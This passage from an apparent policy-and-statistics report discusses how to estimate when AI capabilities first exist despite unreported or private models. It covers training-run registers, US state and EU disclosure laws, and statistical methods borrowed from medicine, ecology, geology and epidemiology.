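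Adding back the 22 unpublished trials would not have corrected the 11 that journals presented as successes. Authors could make a trial look successful by emphasising a different outcome from the one in the original plan. AI developers can likewise choose which benchmarks to publish after seeing the scores, so a complete list of models could still make the models look more capable than they are.

The funds of 1976, the shares on an exchange and the trials at the FDA were all listed before anyone knew how they would turn out, so a researcher could later find out what had happened to each. Fung and Hsieh had no such list for hedge funds. They could estimate the error among funds that had joined a database at some point, but not among those that never joined. AI model databases have the same limitation because they list only announced models.

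### Did registering trials help?

Medical journal editors announced in 2004 that they would publish only trials that researchers had registered at the start. A 2007 US law required the sponsors of many trials to post results on the public register ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of completion.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large, US government-funded trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 reported a significant benefit. Afterwards, when researchers had to register trials in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Registration is a plausible cause of the drop, because it stops researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing the data. But ordinary treatment had also improved, which made it harder for a new drug to beat, and a before-and-after comparison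 cannot separate the two effects.

Turner and colleagues studied antidepressants again in 2022, using 30 trials of four newer drugs. Journals now accurately reported about half of the trials without a positive result, and published results exaggerated the drugs' effect about half as much as before. Thirty trials are too few to measure the improvement precisely.

In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked 4,209 trials that were legally due to report results. Sponsors had posted results for 64% of the trials, and for only 41% by the deadline. The government could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day for missing results but had never done so.

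Some researchers also failed to follow their own registrations. Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009) found that researchers had registered fewer than half of 323 published trials before the trial ended and with a clear main outcome. In 31% of these properly registered trials, the published main outcome differed from the registered one.

Even so, a register that sponsors only partly comply with is far more useful than none. DeVito and colleagues could count the missing results because the register listed the trials. Registration turns truncation into censoring: someone estimating a drug's effect knows how many results are missing and can calculate how bad those results would have to be to change the conclusion.

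### What a register of training runs would contain

An AI equivalent of a trial register would list large training runs before they start and add to each entry as the run proceeds. The example fields below are based on those in trial registers.

| Stage | What the developer enters | What a forecaster could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Start date, planned compute, tests the model will take | How many large runs there are, and whether the developer later changed the tests |
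| End of training | End date, compute used, whether the run finished | How often runs fail |
| First internal use | Date and scores on the planned tests | When a capability existed inside the company |
| Release or shelving | Date, or a yearly note that the model is still private | The internal–public lag, including for models still unreleased |

The first row matters most, because outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate without knowing how many runs began.

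The estimate would still be rough at first. Suppose the register lists 24 runs and developers abandon six. The failure rate is 25%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 47%. In a forecast where compute is the limit, that interval implies an average delay from failures of roughly one to five months. With four times as many runs and the same failure rate, the range narrows to 1.5–3.5 months.

A single run would be harder to define than a single trial, which has a protocol and a fixed end. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies can keep fine-tuning an internal model, connect it to other systems and split it into several variants, with no obvious moment when a new model begins. A register could require a new entry whenever a model's total compute had grown by some fixed proportion, but the model could become much more capable before reaching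 that threshold.

A compute threshold would also leave out most specialised biological models. A threshold low enough to catch them would include a huge number of harmless training runs, so these models would probably need a separate list based on the data or purpose of their training.

### State laws in the United States

No American state requires such a list, although three have passed laws on frontier AI. The laws set the same threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, including any later fine-tuning, and place their heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

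| Law | Takes effect | Who receives reports on internal use | Must developers list unreleased models? | Must they report failed runs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Office in the Department of Financial Services | No | No |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | No | No |

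The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a company as a frontier developer once it starts training a model that uses, or is intended to use, that much compute. The definition therefore covers the company at the point when its run should be entered in a register. But the company doesn't have to tell anyone that the run has started, how large it is or whether it finished.

Public reporting begins when a developer deploys a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party for purposes other than development or testing. The developer must publish the release date, the intended uses and other basic facts, and a large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments. The law doesn't require any developer to publish the training compute or the date when training ended, so these reports add little to what a forecaster can find in a model database.

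A separate duty covers some unreleased models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The summary would not need to include a model that the developer trained and then shelved without using.

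Even a model in heavy internal use could be hard to recognise in these summaries, because the law doesn't require them to name models, date them or give scores. Kwon and Casper note that the state receives no underlying test data and has no independent way to check what a company writes. Americans for Responsible Innovation makes the same criticism of the law as a whole in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), and expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

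Quarterly reporting is also slow relative to the lag between internal use and public release. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) quotes METR's finding that, at four companies, the internal frontier was about two months ahead of the public one on average. Suppose a company starts using a model at a random point in the quarter, releases it two months later and reports when the quarter ends. The state would learn of the model before the public in two cases out of three. The average warning would be about 20 days, counting the remaining cases as zero. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview by 24 February, so a report at the end of March would have come a week before the public announcement.

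Nobody outside government can use the confidential summaries, because they are exempt from California's public records law. Turner and colleagues, by contrast, obtained some of the FDA's reviews through freedom-of-information requests. An earlier version of the bill would have put risk assessments of internal models in the public reports, but amendments replaced them with the summaries, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. From January 2027 the state will publish anonymised totals each year, but only of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone.

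New York and Illinois copied much of this and also require large developers to register, which California does not. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a company to file a statement with its names, addresses, major owners and contacts before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state. The regulator then knows which companies to ask, but not which models they have. The statement must also contain "all the information required by the office", which might allow New York to ask for a list of runs without a new law. Illinois uses almost the same wording.

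Illinois has the strongest checks. It is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, and the audit covers whether the company met its duty to send quarterly summaries. An auditor could therefore notice that a company had left an important internal model out of a summary. The company must then publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report, but the report need not include the number of models or their dates, because the audit tests whether the company followed the rules.

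A smaller provision in Illinois requires developers to provide the risk summaries in their public reports in a machine-readable format, which would let a database maintainer such as Epoch AI collect them automatically.

The thresholds also leave gaps. Behemoth used only about half the compute needed for these laws to apply. A developer with revenue below $500 million doesn't have to send summaries of internal use, however large its model. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that only a few companies and models may currently meet the thresholds, though the number could rise quickly by 2030.

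### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring notice before a run's outcome is known. Article 52 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model crosses the Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk, or after the provider learns that it will. Since companies plan their largest runs well in advance, they may have to notify the Commission before training ends. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

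It is unsettled whether any of this applies to a model that stays inside a company. The Act covers general-purpose models that a provider places on the EU market, and its definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. On a simple reading, the Act covers neither private models nor failed training runs.

Pistillo finds a stronger argument for including models used internally. To do real work with a model, a company usually builds it into a larger system with tools and access to the company's computers. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a provider who puts such a system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. The Commission's guidelines also list use in internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market.

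The same recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that uses a private model to build its next commercial one might struggle to rely on that exception, but its interpretation is not settled. None of these arguments clearly applies to a model that a company trained but never used.

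A code of practice sets out how providers can comply. Companies that sign it submit a detailed report on each model, with evaluation results, when they place the model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for models used only internally, regulators mostly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures, plus reports of serious incidents. The detailed report must also describe how the company has used the model to develop other models, so it may reveal that the company used the model privately before release. Regulators get this history only for models good enough to release, just as a database gets a hedge fund's earlier returns only if the fund later joins.

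### Objections to reporting more

Companies have good reasons to keep training runs private. R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* argues that even SB 53's public reports could expose trade secrets or vulnerabilities and impose heavy compliance costs. A register would reveal more, since competitors would learn from its first entry that a large run was under way months before any release.

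In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers disclose how internal models relate to public ones, how the internal models score on a few benchmarks for AI research, and what share of computing power they use. They accept that such details could reveal a company's strategy, and that news of a shift towards internal use could push rivals to speed up. They therefore suggest giving sensitive details only to regulators or auditors, and publishing summaries or waiting a short time before publishing the rest.

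Confidential reporting protects secrets, but only officials with access would know when a capability first existed. Other forecasters would still be fitting trend lines to released models. A regulator could help them without disclosing individual runs by publishing, a year late, how many large runs companies had started, how many they had abandoned, and the average time to release. If that time were growing by four months a year, the published figure would be four months too short, but still better than none. With so few companies at the frontier, though, even totals might let competitors work out which company had started or abandoned a run.

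Security is a harder objection to answer than trade secrets, because a list of the most capable private models would help anyone planning to steal one. California already limits access to its internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to see them. A register could also leave out technical details and the computers' locations, since a forecaster needs only dates, compute and test results.

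The register itself should cost little. Kumar and Manning forecast only 24 released models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2026, so even if companies abandoned or withheld as many again, the register would have about 50 entries. Testing is the main expense. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report benchmark scores after each major update to an internal model, or every 90 days if that comes sooner, and note that companies already run these benchmarks for public releases. Reporting after each major update would also reveal new models sooner than a fixed quarterly schedule would.

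Their proposal covers models that companies use for important internal tasks, so it would capture few failed or shelved runs. That scope suits their purpose, which is to show whether internal use is safe. Forecasters also need records of the failed and shelved runs, but companies have little incentive to document them.

Enforcement could be as weak as it was for clinical trials. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about 0.3% of the estimated cost of training GPT-4.5. A company that wanted to hide a run might well accept that risk. An unreported training run is also harder to notice than a missing trial result, because patients and doctors outside the company know that a trial took place. Auditors who can see a company's computing bills would have the best chance of finding an unreported run.

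State rules may not last. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, though the states are converging on similar laws. KPMG says it is unclear whether the federal government will challenge the three laws under a December 2025 executive order.

California is considering further requirements. An executive order of September 2026 asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent checks and on auditors who work inside companies (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed mandatory third-party oversight, among other measures (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). None of these measures is law. An auditor inside a company could see runs begin and end, and could therefore keep the kind of list that Elton, Gruber and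 Blake had for 1976.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law's purpose as generating evidence for later policy. A list of training runs would provide such evidence for forecasts of when a capability first exists. It would help less with forecasts of the first open-weight release, because that date may depend on developers such as Z.ai in China, whose runs an American state would struggle to track.

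## Statistical methods for estimating what is missing

Until developers have to register their training runs, forecasters can only estimate what the databases lack. Nowcasting corrects for models that are added late. Economists, ecologists and geologists have developed methods for other kinds of gaps.

| Method | What it estimates | Missing models it can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Selection model | The trend among all known models, tested or untested | Known models without a score |
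| Worst-case bounds | The range of answers that the missing cases allow | Any, including secret ones, if the forecaster can cap their lead |
| Two-list count | How many models exist | Models that somebody could have listed but nobody did |
| Fossil dating | When a capability first existed | Earlier models that could have shown the capability in public but did not |

Only the selection model seems to have a published use on AI records, so the AI examples for the other three are illustrations.

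### Modelling the chance of inclusion

An economist who studies wages sees them only for people with jobs, who may be able to earn more than people without jobs. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, treated this as a problem of a missing variable and showed how to estimate that variable. The method has two equations. The first gives the chance that a case is in the data:

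*chance of inclusion = Φ(v)*.

Here *v* combines whatever makes inclusion more or less likely, such as a model's size or developer, and *Φ(v)* is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *v*. The second equation gives the average result among the included cases:

*average of included models = trend + ρσλ(v)*, where *λ(v) = φ(v)/Φ(v)*.

*σ* is the spread of scores around the trend, and *φ(v)* is the height of the bell curve at *v*. *ρ* is the correlation between the unrecorded influences on inclusion and those on capability. If testers pick models that look promising in ways the database doesn't record, *ρ* is positive and the tested models score above the trend. The formula for entry floors is the special case in which *ρ* is 1, because inclusion then depends only on the score.

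A forecaster first estimates *v* from all the models, tested and untested, and then adds *λ(v)* to the trend regression. Suppose the average score of all models rises 14 points a year, *σ* is 10 and *ρ* is 0.5. Two years ago testers tested 84% of new models, and now they test 16%. Selection raised the average among tested models by 1.4 points then and by 7.6 points now, so that average has risen 17.1 points a year. Someone who extended that trend would expect the next 40-point rise to take 28 months, but it would take 34.

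The correction works only if the regression can separate *λ(v)* from the trend. When the chance of a test depends only on the date, *λ(v)* rises with time, as the trend does. If testers scored half of all models midway through the two years, selection added 4.0 points at that time, only half a point below a straight line from 1.4 to 7.6. Noise in the scores could easily hide a difference that small.

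The forecaster therefore needs an *instrument*, a variable that affects whether a model gets tested but is unrelated to how capable it is. The assumption that it is unrelated to capability is the one most likely to fail. For example, the number of other models released in the same week might work as an instrument for METR, which can test only a few at a time. But if developers rush out their strongest models to answer a rival, weeks with many releases also have more capable models, and the instrument is invalid. *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model* (2023) warns that an invalid instrument can make the corrected regression unreliable.

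Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how much the instrument matters, using simulated data with known true values and a *ρ* of 0.9. With a valid instrument, Heckman's correction left an average error of 0.002 for the kinds of case that selection tended to exclude, where random noise had a standard deviation of 0.5. Without one, the error was 0.778. A second version of the correction, also without an instrument, produced 90% intervals whose centres were off by 0.582. These intervals contained the true value 85% of the time, but only because they were very wide.

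Howe also tried a common alternative, which gives more weight to included cases that had a low chance of inclusion. Even with exact knowledge of those chances, the average error was 0.678, compared with 0.441 without any correction. Weighting could also increase the error for AI models. If testers ignore small developers' models unless they seem exceptional, counting each tested model several times to represent the untested ones makes small developers look better than they are.

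The only use of this method on AI records is in the same paper. Howe used results from Papers with Code, a website that collected benchmark scores until 2025, to try to estimate how researchers choose which scores to report, but had no instrument. In 8 of 13 fits, the estimated correlation hit its limit of plus or minus 1, a sign that the data could not determine it. Two of the other estimates were 0.87, for a pair of image-recognition tests, and −0.90, for machine translation, so the direction of the bias was unclear. Howe presents this as a warning and suggests that conference page limits or the tests' release dates might serve as instruments.

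A good instrument would help with the thousands of models in Epoch AI's database that have no ECI score, but not with secret models, because the first step needs a record of each untested model. The correction also applies to the average model, whereas a capability arrives as soon as the best model has it.

### How far the missing cases could change the answer

Researchers who know nothing about the missing cases can still work out how much those cases could change an estimate. *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (Manski, 1988) does this for a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis. Interviewers spoke to 106 men but could find only 64 of them six months later, and 21 of those 64 had a home. If none of the 42 missing men had found a home, the share of all the men with homes was 21/106, or 20%. If all of them had, it was 63/106, or 59%.

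In general, if *a* is the share of all cases in which researchers observed the outcome, and *m* is the share of cases that are missing, then

*a ≤ true share ≤ a + m*.

The range is always as wide as the missing share. A larger survey doesn't narrow it if the same proportion of people go missing.

Suppose 100 known AI models exceed some compute threshold. Testers have tried 70 of them on a hacking test, and 14 passed. Depending on how the 30 untested models would do, between 14% and 44% of all the models could pass. Assuming that the untested models resemble the tested ones gives a single estimate of 20%, but Manski (2026) argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that this assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions give more precise answers that deserve less trust.

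To estimate a range for an average, the researcher also has to assume the lowest and highest values that the missing cases could have, because one missing case with an enormous value could move the average by any amount. The width of the range is then the gap between those two values multiplied by the share of cases that are missing.

The date of first existence is harder to bound than an average, because it depends on a single model. One hidden model could hold the record, so the range is as wide with one hidden model as with a hundred. A cap on the internal–public lag limits it. If a public model will first reach a threshold in *T* months, and developers never keep such a model private for more than *L* months, then

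*T − L ≤ months until first existence ≤ T*.

In the earlier example, public models were 5.1 months away from an ECI score of 180.

| Longest possible lag | Earliest date of first existence | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.1 months from now | 5.1 months from now |
| 7 months | 1.9 months ago | 5.1 months from now |
| 10 months | 4.9 months ago | 5.1 months from now |

These ranges do not include uncertainty in the public date. Starting from the ECI trend line instead of the current record puts the public crossing 9.6 months away. With a seven-month cap, allowing for both starting points widens the range to between 1.9 months ago and 9.6 months from now. The method gives no reason to consider the middle of that range more likely than the ends.

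The weak point of the bounds is the assumed cap on the lag. GPT-4 and o1 had lags of seven and ten months, but a model that is still secret could have a longer one. METR's average of two months at four companies can't serve as a cap, because some lags will be longer than the average. Bounds can cover secret models when the other methods can't, but only because the forecaster supplies the missing information by assuming a cap.

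Combining several sources can narrow the range. Suppose staff interviews imply a lag of one to seven months, and a cloud company's records imply three to ten. If both are right about the same lag, it is between three and seven months. If the ranges did not overlap, at least one source would be wrong. In a medical example from Manski, the two widest of three ranges determine the combined range, so an imprecise source can be worth keeping even when a more precise one exists.

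In 1954, Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested worst-case calculations for surveys, but Cochran later judged the resulting errors too large to be useful. Manski argues that researchers should admit when their data cannot support a stronger conclusion, and that planners can still act on a wide range. For example, they can choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the loss compared with the best choice in hindsight. Suppose preparing for a capability now wastes $1 million if it arrives late, while waiting costs an extra $10 million if it already exists. Preparing has the smaller worst-case regret, so a planner could choose it without deciding which date is more likely.

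### Counting models from two lists

The hacking example started with a known total of 100 models, but forecasters often don't know how many models exist. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and then catching a second sample. *On the Versatility of Capture-Recapture Modeling* derives the formula from one expectation: marked animals should make up about the same share of the second sample as of the whole population. With two lists of models instead of two catches,

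*estimated total = (length of first list × length of second list) / models on both*.

If one list has 400 models, another has 250, and 200 appear on both, the first list contains 80% of the second. It should then contain about 80% of all models, so the total is 400/0.8 = 500. The lists name 450 different models between them, which leaves about 50 on neither. Allowing only for chance, the 95% range for the total is roughly 480 to 520.

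Researchers have used the method to estimate the number of faults in software and the number of academic papers on a topic, according to *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018). The survey *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) reports that in experiments on Wikidata, a large public database of facts, such estimators reached the true number of missing entries for five of eight categories. Nobody appears to have tried the method on AI model databases, although *Ecosystem Graphs* (2023) describes a Stanford catalogue that could serve as a second list. The catalogue covers foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses), and outsiders could propose additions.

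The assumption most likely to fail is that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list makes a model no more likely to be on the other. Famous models get onto every list, and obscure ones tend to be on none. The invented numbers below produce the same lists as before.

| | Models that exist | On first list | On second list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent models | 250 | 240 | 200 | 192 |
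| Obscure models | 1,000 | 160 | 50 | 8 |
| All models | 1,250 | 400 | 250 | 200 |

The formula still gives 500 models when there are really 1,250. Applying it to each group separately gives the right answers, but the forecaster needs a way to tell the groups apart. The second estimate is also based on only eight matches. Five matches would have given 1,600 obscure models, and 12 would have given 667.

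Copying between lists has an even stronger effect. Epoch AI drew partly on existing datasets of AI papers. If the first list had copied all 250 models from the second, it would have 450 models, and the formula would estimate a total of 450, as if none were missing.

With three or more lists, researchers can allow for some dependence between them. The usual models still assume no interaction involving all the lists at once, according to *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies such methods to deaths in the Gaza conflict. Wesson et al. (2022) point out in *Evaluating tools for capture recapture model selection* that the best way to choose among these models is also uncertain.

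The lists also have to count the same things. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares two databases of AI harm, one with 1,460 incidents and the other with 9,218. Their definitions of an incident differ slightly, and the smaller one sometimes groups related events under one title, so matching their entries would be difficult. Lists of models have the same problem when one records only the largest version of a model and another records every version. If a researcher overlooked 20 of the 200 matches, the estimate would rise from 500 to 556. If 50 models on the second list were ineligible for the first, removing them would lower the estimate from 500 to 400.

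A related statistic, the Good–Turing estimate, needs only one set of observations. It divides the number of items seen exactly once by the total number of observations to estimate the chance that the next observation will be new. If news reports mention AI models 1,000 times and 30 of those models appear only once, the chance that the next mention is of a new model is about 3%. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies this method to text that language models produce, and *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) considers how many theorems the models have learned. Neither paper estimates the number of missing models.

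All these counts leave out models that had no chance of appearing on any list, such as those unknown outside their companies. If 300 such models existed, the two lists would still have 400 and 250 entries with 200 in common, and the estimate would still be 500. To count secret models this way, researchers would need two lists from sources with inside access, such as a cloud company's billing records and a regulator's confidential filings.

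### Dating a capability like a fossil species

Geologists rarely find the very first member of a species, so the oldest known fossil is almost certainly younger than the species itself. Strauss and Sadler (1989), in *Classical Confidence Intervals and Bayesian Probability Estimates*, use the gaps between finds to estimate how much is missing at each end of the record. If *n* finds lie at random, with no period richer than another, over an observed range *R*, then

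*expected gap before the first find = R/(n − 1)*,

which is the average gap between neighbouring finds. The 95% limit on the gap is

*R × (0.05^(−1/(n−1)) − 1)*.

Gingerich and Uhen (1998), who wanted to date the origin of early whales, give a simple derivation of the 95% confidence limit on the true range in *Classical Confidence Intervals for Temporal Ranges*. The latest find fixes one end of the range. If the observed range is a share *q* of the true one, the chance that the other *n* − 1 finds all fall inside the observed range is *q*^(*n*−1). The limit is the true range at which that chance drops to 5%.

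Suppose researchers publish ten demonstrations of AI models breaking into a network without help, spread over 18 months. The expected gap before the first demonstration is 18/9 = 2 months, and the 95% limit is about 7.1 months. The limit depends heavily on the number of demonstrations.

| Demonstrations over 18 months | Expected gap before the first | 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.0 months | 62.5 months |
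| 5 | 4.5 months | 20.1 months |
| 10 | 2.0 months | 7.1 months |
| 20 | 0.9 months | 3.1 months |

A real case provides a rough check on the formula. Developers announced models with sophisticated exploit-building skills on 7 April, 9 June and 14 August 2026, a range of 129 days. The formula estimates that the first such model existed about nine weeks before the first announcement. Anthropic's staff were using an early Claude Mythos Preview at least six weeks before that announcement. The agreement is mostly luck, since the 95% limit extends almost 15 months back and the first two announcements came from the same company.

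The assumption of an even spread is the most likely to fail. Demonstrations of an AI capability usually become more frequent, because more models acquire it and more people test for it. Early demonstrations are therefore further apart than later ones, and the gap before the first is likely to be longer than average. If the frequency grows in proportion to the time since the capability first existed, the correct 95% limit on that gap for ten demonstrations over 18 months would be 20.5 months. The simple formula's limit of 7.1 months would include the true date only 53% of the time, and a forecaster who used it would usually estimate that the capability arrived later than it did. Solow (2003), in *Estimation of stratigraphic ranges when fossil finds are not randomly distributed*, describes the same false precision when fossils become scarcer towards the end of a species' range.

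One solution is to measure the gap by the number of opportunities to find something instead of by time. *Confidence intervals on stratigraphic ranges with nonrandom distributions of fossil horizons* does this using the chance of recovering a fossil at each point in the rock, which geologists have to know independently. For AI, the equivalent could be the number of tests. If testers ran 90 suitable tests during the 18 months, the average gap between the ten demonstrations was ten tests. If they had been running only two tests a month before the first demonstration, ten tests would have taken five months, and the 95% limit would be almost 18 months. This method would require testers to publish their failed tests too, and it would still assume that every test had the same chance of success, although newer models succeed more often.

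*Adaptive Credible Intervals On Stratigraphic Ranges When Recovery Potential Is Unknown* uses the positions of fossil finds to estimate how the chance of discovery varies. In simulations, its intervals contained the true date about as often as their stated probability implied. But ten demonstrations of a capability give little information about how quickly demonstrations were becoming more frequent.

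Epidemiologists have used similar methods to date the first case of a disease, which is closer to dating a new capability. In *Dating first cases of COVID-19*, Roberts, Rossman and Jarić (2021) reversed a method for dating extinctions and applied it to the earliest five to ten dates with reported cases in each country. They estimated that China's first case occurred on 17 November 2019, with a 95% limit of 4 October.

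Old samples and records supported some of their results for other countries better than others. The limit for France was 4 January 2020, but a review of hospital records found a patient from 27 December. For Italy, they left out one case as suspiciously early and got 20 February. Including it gave 1 January, closer to 18 December, when sewage samples contained the virus. A forecaster would likewise have to decide whether to include an early, disputed demonstration of a dangerous capability.

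Jijón, Czuppon and colleagues (2024), in *Using early detection data to estimate the date of emergence*, found that corrected case data also greatly changed the Chinese estimate. They instead simulated how infections multiply and how often doctors detect them, then kept the simulations that resembled 3,072 early cases in Wuhan. This put the first infection on 28 November, with a 95% range of 2 November to 9 December. Because the simulation includes growth, the method still works when cases are recorded at an increasing rate. In tests on simulated outbreaks, its central estimate was within two or three days of the true date.

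An AI version of this method would require estimates of how quickly a capability spreads between developers and what share of capable models are demonstrated publicly. Jijón and colleagues could take a 15% chance of detection from earlier research, but no such figure exists for dangerous AI capabilities.

Fossil dating also misses any delay that affects every demonstration equally. If all developers waited seven months before showing what their models could do, the ten demonstrations would still span 18 months, and the expected gap would still be two months. Roberts and colleagues had the same problem. Their method dates the first symptoms that a doctor could have reported, so estimating the date of infection requires going back further by the incubation period. A forecaster would similarly have to add the seven months to the two-month gap, which would mean the capability first existed about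 nine months before the first demonstration.
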